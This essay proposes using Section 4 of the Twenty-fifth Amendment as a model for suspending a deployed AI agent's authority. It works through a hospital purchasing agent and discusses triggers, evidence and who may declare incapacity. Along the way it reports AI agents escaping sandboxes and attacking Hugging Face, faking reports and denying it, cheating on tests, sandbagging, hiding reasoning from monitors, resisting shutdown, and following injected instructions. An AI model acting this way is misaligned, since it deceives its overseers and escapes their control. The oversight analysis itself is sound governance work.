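# Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment as a template for temporarily suspending an AI system's authority

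## What Section 4 does, and what an AI agent's authority consists of

The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution, ratified in 1967, governs what happens when a president dies, resigns or becomes unable to do the job. Section 4 covers a president who cannot govern and cannot, or will not, admit it. It allows the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments to take away the president's powers immediately by sending a letter to Congress. The president stays in office while the vice president exercises those powers as Acting President. The president may demand them back, and Congress may then have to settle the matter by a vote.

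An incumbent can therefore lose the powers of an office without being removed from it. People who supervise AI agents may need something similar. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. Someone who has begun to distrust an agent may want to stop it acting immediately without destroying it, because the suspicion could be wrong, and if it is right, investigators will want to examine the system as it was. Whether a procedure written for one human officeholder can work for software depends on what the procedure contains and what can be suspended in an AI agent.

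The original Constitution passed a disabled president's powers to the vice president, but it didn't specify who should decide that a president was disabled, and lawyers disagreed about whether the president could take the powers back. *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (Neale, 2018) describes what followed. James Garfield lived for 79 days after he was shot in July 1881, and signed one official paper in that time. The cabinet agreed unanimously that Vice President Chester Arthur should take over the duties, but split on whether Garfield could reclaim them, and in the end did nothing. Arthur went home to New York because he didn't want to look like a usurper. The annotation in Justia's *Twenty-Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution* describes Garfield as in a coma throughout, but Neale reports that he was lucid for much of the time. That is the harder case, because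 a president who is sometimes lucid can object. After a stroke in October 1919 paralysed Woodrow Wilson's left side, his wife, doctor and private secretary screened his visitors and reportedly made policy decisions for him. When Wilson found out that Secretary of State Robert Lansing had been calling the cabinet together without him, he demanded Lansing's resignation. John F. Kennedy died within an hour of being shot in November 1963, but his death made Congress consider what would have happened if he had lingered in a coma, and the amendment followed.

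### The procedure and its deadlines

In order, the steps of Section 4 are these:

1. The vice president and at least eight of the 15 principal officers, who are the heads of the executive departments, sign a written declaration. It must describe the president as "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office", a phrase that the amendment leaves undefined. They send the declaration to the Speaker of the House and to the president pro tempore of the Senate, the senator who presides when the vice president is absent.
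2. The vice president immediately becomes Acting President. The transfer does not wait for a hearing, a medical certificate or a vote in Congress.
3. The president may at any time send the same two officers of Congress a written declaration that no inability exists.
4. The vice president and a majority of the principal officers then have four days to declare again that the president is unable. If they do not, the president takes the powers back.
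5. If they do, the dispute goes to Congress, which must assemble within 48 hours if it is not already in session.
6. Congress has 21 days to decide. The period runs from the receipt of the second declaration or, if Congress was out of session, from the date by which it had to assemble.
7. The vice president continues as Acting President only if two-thirds of the members voting in each house find the president unable. Otherwise the president resumes the powers. That is also the default outcome if Congress lets the 21 days pass without voting.

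Congress can pass a law replacing the principal officers with another body at steps 1 and 4, but it has not done so. It cannot replace the vice president, without whom no declaration takes effect.

*The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) says Congress can take at most 23 days to decide, the 48 hours plus the 21 days. With the four days of step 4, a dispute can last 27 days from the president's denial. *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (Just Security, 2026) puts the whole sequence at less than 30 days, but that holds only if the president objects promptly, because step 3 has no deadline. A president who never objects stays in office without powers until the term ends, and one who objects and loses can object again the next day. Neale finds no limit on the number of attempts.

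Two details of timing remain open to argument, namely who governs during the dispute and exactly when power transfers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1* (2024), the vice president stays in charge during the four days, and the framers "appear to have understood" that this would continue while Congress deliberated. Just Security holds that power transfers when the vice president sends the letter, whether or not anyone has received it, while Neale thinks the wording suggests that the two officers of Congress must receive it first. The difference is probably minutes for a letter from the White House to the Capitol, but it would matter more for software that can spend money in the interval.

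Section 3 of the amendment lets a president hand over power voluntarily. A president who is unable to govern, or expects to be, writes to the same two officers of Congress, and the vice president acts as president until the president writes again. The president needs nobody's agreement to return, and the drafters did not intend the vice president and cabinet to be able to contest the return. George W. Bush used Section 3 for colonoscopies in 2002 and 2007, and Joe Biden used it in 2021. Ronald Reagan followed the same steps for cancer surgery in 1985, but his letter said he did not think the drafters had such a case in mind. These transfers lasted hours.

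Impeachment differs from both sections because a president convicted by the Senate loses the office as well as its powers, and no later declaration of fitness can restore either. Section 4 transfers only the powers, so anyone who wants to remove a president permanently must use impeachment or wait for an election.

Nobody has invoked Section 4. Reagan's aides discussed it while surgeons operated on him after the shooting of March 1981, but dropped the idea when they heard that he would recover. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026) still described the use of Section 4 as a possibility. Lawyers therefore know steps 3 to 7 only from the text and the congressional debates of 1965, and anyone who borrows the procedure is borrowing an untested design.

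### The parts of an AI agent

A deployed AI agent has several parts, which different people control. The central part is a model. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and copying the weights copies the model. As the agent works, it also accumulates state, which consists of memory of earlier tasks, the text it is currently working from, unfinished jobs and logs. Two agents with identical weights can therefore have very different state.

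Neither the weights nor the state can do anything in the world without a program to run the model and carry out its requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only produces a request, and the email goes out because a program with access to the account reads that request. Usually several programs share this work, including one that drives the model and others that connect it to outside tools. These programs depend on credentials, the passwords and digital keys that a bank or mail service checks before carrying out a program's request.

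Two organisations are typically involved in the assembly. The provider develops and supplies the model or system, and the deployer uses it in its own operations. Where the provider runs the model on its own servers, the deployer may never hold the weights, although it usually decides which accounts the agent can access. The European Union's AI Act follows this division. According to Perez, the provider of a high-risk system must build in a means of stopping it, and the deployer must ensure that people oversee it in practice and must suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

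An agent's authority is what it is permitted and technically able to do: its credentials, its access to tools, the tasks it has taken on for others and the limits on its spending or commands. What it is permitted to do does not depend on its own view. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines authority as the behaviour that an agent's mandate allows, "established independently of the agent's own policy". Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but cannot establish under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone had validly granted it. In a suspension, the greater danger is that an agent keeps its technical access after losing its permission. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls an agent with no operative mandate "autonomous", a definition that would cover an agent whose deployer cancelled its mandate but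 forgot to cancel its passwords.

In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI agent to order and pay for its supplies, from gloves to anaesthetics. An outside company, the provider, runs the model on its own servers, and the hospital group is the deployer. The agent holds credentials that let it spend up to 2 million dollars a day. Its state includes several hundred open orders and a record of which suppliers tend to deliver late. Five human officers oversee it: the heads of purchasing, finance, pharmacy, information security and patient safety. If some of them came to doubt the payments it was making, they could ask for three different things.

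They could ask the provider to delete the model, but that is removal, a poor response when they only have doubts. A provider that supplies the same model to other customers will refuse. If the provider does delete it, nobody can later test whether the model was at fault. Deleting the agent's state as well would destroy the list of open orders. Deletion would not cancel the payment credentials, which would still work for any other program that held them.

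They could switch the agent off by stopping the program. The model would produce nothing, and its weights would survive. But the agent would lose any state the program had not saved, payments already scheduled at the bank would still go out, and the credentials would remain valid. If a person or an automatic crash-recovery process restarted the program, the agent would regain everything it had before except the unsaved state.

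Or they could withdraw its authority. The hospital tells the bank to refuse the agent's credentials and tells suppliers to ignore its orders. The agent can keep running and drafting purchases, but none will go through. Its weights and state stay in place, and the hospital can reverse the step by issuing new credentials. This is suspension, and it corresponds to what Section 4 does to a president. Perez gives the technical reason to expect it to work: the program is conventional software, and revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will stop it "whatever the model produces".

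American legislators have begun to draw part of this distinction. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Kill Switch bill in Congress would require developers of agentic models to build in a way to throttle, suspend or fully turn off the model, and to preserve forensic records after an incident. Agents can also combine the acts. In one case that Perez recounts, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and, in a single exchange, got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. If the stranger had only stopped the program, a restart would probably have repaired the damage.

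Withdrawing an AI agent's authority removes only the powers someone granted it. A capable agent may find others, which is a problem Section 4 never had to deal with. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out to the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. Revoking an agent's credentials does not remove access it gained by breaking in. The comparison with Section 4 suits an agent that acts through the accounts its deployer gave it, as the hospital's agent does, but it weakens as agents get better at acquiring access for themselves.

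### Which roles have a counterpart

A model from outside AI law is useful because existing AI rules leave much about stopping a system unspecified. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act has provisions on stopping systems but doesn't specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. Section 4 settles most of these matters for the presidency, although it doesn't specify the evidence required either. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply Section 4 to AI systems, so the pairings below are original analysis.

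| In the constitutional procedure | For an AI agent | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| President | The deployed agent | Well: the incumbent whose powers others may suspend |
| Office | The job the deployer has assigned, such as buying supplies | Well |
| Powers and duties | The agent's authority | Well; a deployer can list credentials and limits exactly |
| Vice president, as a necessary signatory | A human officer whose consent every declaration requires | Only if the deployer creates such a post |
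| Vice president, as Acting President | A substitute: staff, an older system or another agent | Partly; the substitute need not have any say in the declaration |
| The 15 principal officers | The human overseers, five in the hospital example | Well in form |
| Speaker and president pro tempore, who receive the declarations | The services that check credentials | Partly; these services must act on the message as well as receive it |
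| The president's written denial | A challenge by the agent, or by a person on its behalf | Uncertain |
| Congress | A deciding body separate from the officers who made the declaration | Few deployers have one |
| Section 3 letter | An agent that hands a task back to a human when it meets something unexpected | Partly |
| Impeachment and conviction | Removal, by deletion, retirement or replacement | Well in effect |
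| Election | No counterpart | |
| Fixed term | No counterpart | |
| A single body | No counterpart | |

The vice president fills two rows because Section 4 has the same person help make the declaration and take over the powers. An AI deployment can give these jobs to different people. In the hospital, the head of finance might sign the declaration while purchasing staff do the agent's work by telephone, so the signer would gain no power by signing.

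The fact that nobody elects an AI agent matters most for the later steps of the procedure. A declaration under Section 4 sets aside the voters' choice of president, so it makes sense to give the president a way to regain power and to make a long suspension hard to sustain. If suspending the hospital's purchasing agent calls for a hearing and a deadline, it must be for other reasons, such as protecting patients who depend on the deliveries or a provider whose business would suffer if a hospital suspended its product on a rumour. These are real reasons, but weaker than a national vote, so a designer who copies all of Section 4's protections will probably protect the agent too much.

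An AI agent's suspension can also continue indefinitely, because its deployment may have no fixed term. A president's suspension ends with the term at the latest, even if nobody contests the declaration. If the five officers suspend the agent and nobody objects, it can sit unused for years until someone clears the server, and the hospital will have removed it without anyone deciding to.

A president is also one person, so a declaration needs only to name that person. But the same model weights can run in many places at once, and each copy has its own state and sometimes its own credentials. About twelve hundred agents took part in the OpenAI incident and seven hundred of them joined the attack, so a declaration against any one of them would have achieved very little. Whoever suspends an AI agent has to specify whether the suspension covers one running copy, every copy the deployer controls,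 or the model wherever it runs.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that the power to shut down or correct a governing agent must be "technically guaranteed rather than merely legally specified", and finds no analogue for this requirement in institutions staffed by humans. Section 4 works entirely by legal specification. A president who had lost the powers of the office could still give an order by telephone, but the order would fail because the person who answered would know about the declaration and refuse to obey. A bank's payment system checks only whether a credential is valid. If all five of the hospital's officers signed a declaration but nobody told the bank, the agent could still spend its 2 million dollars that day.

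## Define what counts as incapacity

At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, John Dickinson asked what "disability" covered in the clause on presidential succession and who would judge it. The records contain no reply. The Twenty-fifth Amendment specifies who judges but does not define inability, so officials considering a declaration have no test in the text to apply. A hospital group writing a similar rule for its AI purchasing agent could also leave incapacity undefined, or it could write a definition. Some of the drafters' reasons for leaving the meaning open also apply to software.

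### Why the drafters left "unable" undefined

*Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning* (Gustafson, 2009) traces the decision to leave inability undefined through the debates of 1965. Representative Richard Poff told the House that a definition in the Constitution would have "a rigidity which, in application, might sometimes be unrealistic". Nobody could list in advance every physical, mental or emotional condition that might prevent a president from doing the job. A working group on presidential disability faced the same problem in the 1990s. One of its subcommittees listed conditions "invariably producing complete incapacitation", but two of the subcommittee's members objected that even dementia or a compound fracture would require political as well as medical judgement.

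The working group distinguished impairment, which doctors can diagnose, from inability, which is a political judgement about whether the impaired person can still do the job. Rules for suspending an AI agent should make the same distinction. An engineer can establish that the hospital's agent pays some invoices twice. Whether the hospital can tolerate this until Friday depends on its cash, supplies and alternatives, which the engineer may know nothing about.

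If incapacity is left undefined, whoever has to apply the term must decide the hard cases. In *The Deceptively Clear Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, an essay for the National Constitution Center, Pozen says that a president in a coma is plainly unable to serve, that a president who gives a bad speech is plainly still able to, and that a great many cases in between are debatable. After the Iran-Contra scandal, some White House aides found Ronald Reagan "inattentive and inept", and his staff briefly considered invoking Section 4 before deciding that the facts didn't warrant it.

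Although the text is open-ended, the amendment's sponsors promised Congress that they meant it narrowly. Senator Birch Bayh, who led the effort, first said that the legislation would cover "anything that is imaginable". Senator Robert Kennedy feared that a broad meaning would make a coup easier, and he wanted to be sure that no president would lose power for an unpopular decision. At his suggestion, Bayh limited Section 4 to cases where the president cannot make or communicate decisions about his own competency. According to the record Gustafson assembles, incompetence, impeachable conduct, poor judgement and laziness do not count either. He concludes that Section 4 applies only to a president too impaired to make or communicate a rational decision to step aside.

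Read strictly, that standard makes the later steps of the procedure largely unnecessary, since a president who can write to Congress denying any inability can evidently communicate. But besides the unconscious or paralysed president, Poff described one whose mental debility prevents any rational decision, "including particularly the decision to stand aside", and such a president might well write that letter.

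### The Yale clinic's three readings

The Peter Gruber Rule of Law Clinic at Yale Law School updated its guide to the amendment in 2026. Its summary in Just Security sorts recent calls to use Section 4 by what the callers took "unable" to mean.

On the narrowest reading, a president is unable to serve only if doctors have diagnosed a disabling condition. Vice President Mike Pence took roughly this view in January 2021, when members of the House asked him to invoke Section 4 against Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol. Under this reading, reckless conduct by a president who has no such diagnosis must be dealt with through impeachment.

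A broader reading lets the vice president and principal officers infer a medical condition from what the president does. Some people who wanted Section 4 used against Trump in 2021 inferred one from his denial of the election result, and critics of Joe Biden inferred one from signs of age. On the broadest reading, a president is "unable" if the vice president and eight principal officers say so, whatever their reasons.

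The clinic prefers the reading that allows inference. It interprets "unable" as covering some situations without a diagnosis, such as a kidnapping, severe alcohol abuse, or a conflict of interest that prevents the president from acting for the country in a particular matter. It rejects the broadest reading because that would turn Section 4 into a vote of no confidence. The drafters wanted someone capable to exercise the president's powers at all times, and they did not design the procedure as a punishment.

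In the clinic's account, one episode that suggests dementia would probably not be enough to infer incapacity. The officers would need a documented pattern of highly erratic decisions or repeated incoherence, and they would have to consult medical experts who know the president's condition. A president who works shorter hours or falls below peak capacity still counts as able as long as he can perform core duties, such as giving rational orders to the armed forces. Disputes over policy or law don't count as incapacity. Neither does corruption, even on extensive evidence, because self-enrichment doesn't prove that a president cannot do the job, and impeachment exists to deal with it. The clinic makes one exception, for a president whose persistent lawlessness leads medical experts to diagnose an inability to tell right from wrong.

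Gustafson's standard and the clinic's differ on an erratic president who can still write a lucid letter. Gustafson is more convincing on what the sponsors told Congress in 1965. The clinic's reading is more useful for AI agents, because fluency is almost no evidence that an agent is working properly. An agent that pays every invoice twice, for example, can still explain clearly why it believes nothing is wrong.

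### The readings applied to the hospital's agent

This report's application of these readings to an AI agent is original analysis. A diagnosis corresponds to a measured fault, which is a departure from a standard that someone set beforehand and can check. An inferred condition corresponds to a fault inferred from a pattern of actions. The broadest reading corresponds to a loss of confidence, in which the officers no longer trust the agent and don't have to give any further reason.

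Suppose the provider updates the model on a Monday, and by Wednesday the agent has paid 300 of 10,000 invoices twice. In an ordinary week it pays two or three of them twice. The finance office can count the duplicates without knowing what went wrong inside the model. This is a measured fault, and it would justify suspension on any of the three readings. In industrial plants, as Perez describes them, sensors likewise shut the process down when a measured condition crosses a threshold that engineers chose in advance.

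Suppose one distributor's share of the agent's orders rises from a tenth to nearly half over four months. Each order is within the agent's limits and has a plausible justification. The agent has crossed no threshold, because nobody thought to set one for a distributor's share of orders. Perez identifies this kind of drift as the common failure in realistic settings, where an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it has crossed a line. Someone who watches the sequence may notice it. In one study he cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened.

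If a hospital accepted only measured faults, it would have to wait until the distributor failed to deliver. Accepting inference would let it act earlier, but the inference may be wrong, since the distributor might be faster than its rivals. The clinic's safeguards also work well here. The officers should have a documented pattern and consult someone who understands such agents but is not responsible for this one.

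In the last case, the agent buys a cheaper brand of surgical glove. The purchase is lawful, within budget and within its mandate, but the surgeons hate the gloves. Loss of confidence is the only ground that would support a suspension. Under the clinic's reasoning, this is a policy dispute and doesn't count as incapacity. That exclusion makes even more sense for the hospital than for the country, because Cabinet members can't rewrite a president's policy, while the hospital can tell the agent to stop buying those gloves without finding it incapacitated. If the hospital uses the emergency procedure for such disputes anyway, the head of pharmacy could win an argument with the head of purchasing by having the agent suspended.

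Officers should have to write down the events that made them suspicious, even though people who work with a system every day may sense trouble before they can describe it, and no voters lose their choice if the officers turn out to be wrong. Officers with a real suspicion can usually point to the events that caused it, which are the beginning of a pattern, and writing them down would take perhaps an hour.

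The sponsors' other exclusions should not carry over unchanged. They ruled out incompetence, poor judgement and laziness because voters are entitled to choose an incompetent or lazy president. A deployer has no duty to tolerate these faults in an agent, and incompetence is the most ordinary reason to suspend one. Agents can also be lazy. In a benchmark of realistic tasks that Perez cites, models showed misaligned behaviour in 26% of the cases that tested for minimising effort, compared with about 16% of those that tested for resisting shutdown.

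### Whether misalignment is incapacity

An agent is misaligned when it competently pursues an aim that its deployer did not set. Suppose the hospital scores its agent on how few shortages the wards report, and the agent starts closing the reports without filling the shelves. The agent is doing the wrong thing well, unlike a program that malfunctions and pays twice.

That looks more like misconduct than incapacity. The sponsors of Section 4 excluded impeachable conduct, and the clinic treats corruption as a matter for impeachment, because an official who abuses power is evidently able to use it. If such an agent were called incapacitated, its provider could respond by showing that it passes every test of competence, even though its competence is not the problem. Incapacity also suggests a condition that may pass. Waiting will not change an aim that training put into the weights, so the likely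 remedy is retraining or replacement.

The case for treating misalignment as incapacity is first that an agent pursuing some other aim cannot be trusted to do its job of keeping the wards supplied, however skilled it is. The officers also usually cannot tell misalignment from a fault at the start, since a closed shortage report looks the same whether the agent closed it because of a bug or a misplaced aim. If the rule covered only faults, they would have to diagnose the model before they could stop it. The comparison with impeachment is also weaker than it looks, because a president keeps the powers of the office until the Senate convicts. A hospital that put misalignment on a separate track with the same feature would leave the agent in charge of the stockroom throughout the inquiry.

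The clinic's examples tend to support this view. A president who has been kidnapped or has a conflict of interest may be healthy and mentally sharp, but still counts as potentially unable because the country cannot rely on that president to act in its interest. An AI agent that follows instructions a fraudster has hidden in a supplier's email is in much the same position as the kidnapped president.

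For the purpose of suspension, the definition of incapacity should include misalignment and name it separately, because restoring a misaligned agent's powers requires different evidence. A test can show that a fault has been repaired, but a misaligned agent may pass the test and then return to its old aim. Statutes in California and New York already cover part of this. They count it as a reportable safety incident when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The statutes require a report, but as Perez points out, they give nobody authority to interrupt the model.

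### The triggers in existing law

Perez found three enacted laws that provide for stopping an AI system in operation, and each sets a different threshold. Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires suspension when a deployer has "reason to consider" that a high-risk system, used according to its instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows a request for emergency shutdown when necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Article 12 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence applies once a serious incident has occurred. The power or duty to act lies with the deployer in the EU, the head of a government agency in Korea, and both firms and agencies in Vietnam.

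These differences would matter in the hospital. If the drift towards one distributor left the operating theatres dependent on it for anaesthetics, and the AI Act classed the agent as high-risk, the European test could be met as soon as the dependence looked dangerous. The Korean test would not be met until patients were about to come to harm, and the Vietnamese test not until something serious had gone wrong. A transitional provision in the Vietnamese law lets the authorities suspend a system because of a risk alone, but only if the system was already running when the law took effect in March 2026, and only during a grace period of 12 to 18 months.

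The duplicate payments might meet neither the European test nor the Korean one, because they threaten the hospital's money rather than its patients. A deployer that took its definition of incapacity from the statutes would then have no rule for the clearest fault in the example. The statutes set a minimum for public protection, so a deployer's own definition has to cover more.

The wording of a trigger also matters less if the regulated firm decides whether its own conduct has met it. Perez calls this the self-judging trigger. Under article 26(5), the deployer decides whether it has reason to consider that there is a risk. It relies on the provider's instructions, has no independent means of finding the risks they leave out, and loses the use of a system it has paid for if it decides that it has such reason. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has the same weakness,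 because signatories promise to restrict or withdraw models with unacceptable risks but decide for themselves what is acceptable. Among the risk-based triggers that Perez surveyed, only Korea's trigger and Vietnam's transitional one do not depend on the firm's judgement.

A company that judges its own AI system can still decide to restrict it. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls, and moved the model to isolated test environments. Nobody outside the company had to prove that the model was dangerous. The standard OpenAI used probably helped, because a firm that must act when it cannot rule out a danger has less room to delay than one that must act only when it has found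 one.

### Evidence that the agent can shape

The people around Woodrow Wilson controlled what others could learn about his condition. An AI agent may control more than that, because it often writes the records its overseers read. In the hospital, the agent keeps the record of which suppliers deliver late. If the officers ask why half the orders now go to one distributor, the best evidence in the agent's favour will be that record.

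Experiments give reason to worry about such files. Perez describes a case study in which AI agents doing financial work under threat of dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when confronted. Models can also deliberately fail tests to hide their abilities. He adds that these experiments use contrived dilemmas and show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

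The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found something similar without threatening the models with dismissal. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's July 2026 study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as a lower bound because the monitor it used to detect cheating may have missed some. An agent's denial should therefore carry very little weight against a declaration, and an admission should carry more, though it is not conclusive.

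AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three other sources of evidence: audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. A declaration will usually rest on monitoring, since the officers have to act before any investigation is complete. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempted unauthorised actions and the pursuit of an unsanctioned strategy. The duplicate payments are mistakes, and closing shortage reports to improve a score is an unsanctioned strategy.

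Typically, one AI model now monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that tests of new models before their release indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the research behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than anticipated.

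*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

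Another test used a monitor that had access only to the model's actions. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried through, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

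Given these results, a definition that required proof of what an agent was aiming at would make the officers depend on reasoning text that is becoming less informative. If it required an alarm from a monitor, they could not suspend an agent whose monitor had missed the problem. A very demanding standard of proof would also make suspension too difficult, because the more evidence an agent can hide, the harder the standard is to meet. Anthropic's safety policy says that where AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and may be able to obscure evidence, the assessment should meet very high evidentiary standards. Perez calls this a poor response to a system that can obscure the evidence, and for a decision to suspend he is right.

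Effects in the outside world are harder to hide. The bank has its own list of payments, suppliers have their own invoices, and a nurse can count the boxes on a shelf. The first person to notice a problem may therefore work for another organization. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Existing AI laws make little use of what outsiders notice. Perez finds that in almost every instrument the knowledge that counts towards a stop comes from the regulated firm, and that under the EU's AI Act the authority only has to take an outsider's complaint into account. A supplier that receives the same payment twice should be able to report it to the hospital by telephone, without any formal standing.

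### A model definition

The definition below is also original. It uses the European threshold, under which a reason to suspect a problem is enough, because a suspension is reversible and the agent may hold the better evidence. An AI agent is incapacitated when the declaring body has reason to believe that:

1. *The deployer can no longer rely on the agent to perform a core duty of its job.* The deployer lists the core duties beforehand. For the hospital they might be to pay the right supplier the right sum once, to keep critical medicines in stock and to report shortages truthfully. A slow or clumsy agent that still does these things is not incapacitated.

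2. *This is because the agent has passed a limit that the deployer set in advance,* such as 20 duplicate payments in a week. Passing the limit settles the matter, even if the officers would rather not act, which removes some of the self-judgement. Gustafson argues that Section 4 does not permit conditional declarations of this kind, since a cabinet could use them to threaten a president over future decisions. An agent has no independence of that sort to protect.

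3. *Or because its actions form a pattern that a qualified person, independent of those who run the agent, attributes to a fault, to an aim the deployer did not set, or to control by someone with no right to instruct it.* This covers drift, misalignment and the fraudster's email. It also covers a capable agent that stays just below every numerical limit. The expert has to find one of these explanations likely, and need not establish which is correct.

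4. *Or because serious harm may follow before anyone can find the cause.* One event is then enough. Bayh's example was a president unconscious for 30 minutes while missiles were on their way. The hospital's might be an order cancelling next week's anaesthetics.

5. *At least part of the evidence comes from records that the agent could not have altered.* Bank statements, stock counts and reports from strangers all qualify. The agent's logs and explanations may add to the evidence, but the officers may not treat a clean log as proof that nothing is wrong.

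6. *The complaint is about more than a lawful action within the agent's mandate that somebody dislikes.* This clause keeps out the surgeons' complaint about their gloves.

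## Choose who may declare it

The people who apply a definition of incapacity can make it strict or loose in practice, so a deployer has to choose them as carefully as it writes the definition. The drafters of Section 4 gave this task to people the president had picked, even though most of them owe the president their jobs. The drafters' reasons also bear on who should be able to suspend an AI agent.

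### Why Section 4 relies on the president's allies

The drafters wanted the declaration to come from people who would notice that something was wrong. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 1965 report, which Neale quotes, described the vice president and cabinet as the people closest to the president, "both politically and physically", and so presumably familiar with the president's condition. Cabinet members see the president weigh options and give orders, while a senator may go weeks without seeing the president.

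The drafters also wanted the declaration to come from people who had no wish to see the president lose power. Some members of Congress feared that officials would use the procedure to displace an elected president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5* (2024), the drafters responded by having officials who "would presumably be loyal to him" start the procedure. If the president's running mate and eight of the president's own appointees call the president unfit, their judgment is much harder to attribute to politics than an opponent's would be.

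This choice has drawbacks, starting with the vice president's veto. Even if all 15 department heads agreed that the president was incapacitated, the president would keep his powers unless the vice president also signed. If the vice presidency is vacant, or the vice president is also ill, nobody can use Section 4. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) lists this gap among the amendment's unsolved problems. When Reagan's aides discussed Section 4 in 1981, they would have needed Vice President George H. W. Bush's signature, but he wasn't there.

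The vice president also gains the powers of the presidency by signing. Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, argues in *The Problem with the 25th Amendment* (2026) that this makes the president's hand-picked deputy a bad choice for the role. A vice president could protect the president against a united cabinet, join the cabinet out of ambition, or trade loyalty for the president's support at a later election. Scholars whom Neale cites expect the conflict of interest mostly to make vice presidents cautious, because one who signs looks like a usurper. Chester Arthur's retreat to New York in 1881 suggests they are right, so the more likely failure is that nobody makes a declaration when the facts justify one.

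The president can dismiss any department head but not the vice president. Reason's *Executive Power* points out that a single cabinet member who disagreed with a plan to invoke Section 4 could inform the president, "potentially triggering a cascade of firings". Acting secretaries would then run the departments. The House Judiciary Committee said in 1965 that acting secretaries could sign a declaration, and most scholars accept this, though they call it a close question. Krishnamurthi and Salib challenge that consensus in *Principal Officers and the Function of Section 4 of the 25th Amendment*. If acting secretaries can't sign, a president who fires a secretary leaves nobody in that department who can.

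### The "other body" that Congress never created

Section 4 lets Congress replace the department heads with "such other body as Congress may by law provide". The committees that approved this clause were lukewarm about it and mainly wanted to give later Congresses flexibility. During the debates, members suggested that Congress might name itself as that body, change the size of the cabinet group, or combine legislators with distinguished outsiders. Others have since proposed doctors or Supreme Court justices.

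Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, proposed such a body in 2017 and again on 14 April 2026. His current bill, *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), provides for 17 members. The party leaders in Congress would appoint eight doctors, four of them psychiatrists, and eight former holders of high office, such as past presidents and attorneys general. Those 16 would elect a chair. No elected official, federal employee or member of the armed forces could serve, so the president could not fire any member of the commission.

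The commission could examine the president only after Congress passed a concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. It would then have 72 hours to examine the president and another 72 to report, and it could consider a refusal to be examined. No power would transfer without the vice president's agreement, and a vice president who disagreed would attach a written explanation.

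Such a commission would be harder to intimidate than a cabinet, but its members wouldn't see the president every day, so they would need an examination. The two time limits add up to six days, so at 2 million dollars a day, the hospital's purchasing agent could spend 12 million while a body built on this plan reached its conclusion.

Rep. Jamie Raskin's office says in *Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity* that, if a commission were created, the vice president could act with either the cabinet or the commission. But the Congressional Research Service says that a review body would displace the cabinet. A deployer that adds outsiders should specify whether they provide a second route to a declaration or replace the existing one.

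The bill has not become law. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees, including Judiciary, on the day Raskin introduced it. Democrats won the House in November 2026 (ABC News, *Democrats take the House*, 2026), and *Poised to head the House Judiciary Committee, Raskin considers impeaching Trump* (Barker, 2026) describes Raskin as the likely next chair of that committee. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Raskin would have to reintroduce it, and the president could veto it.

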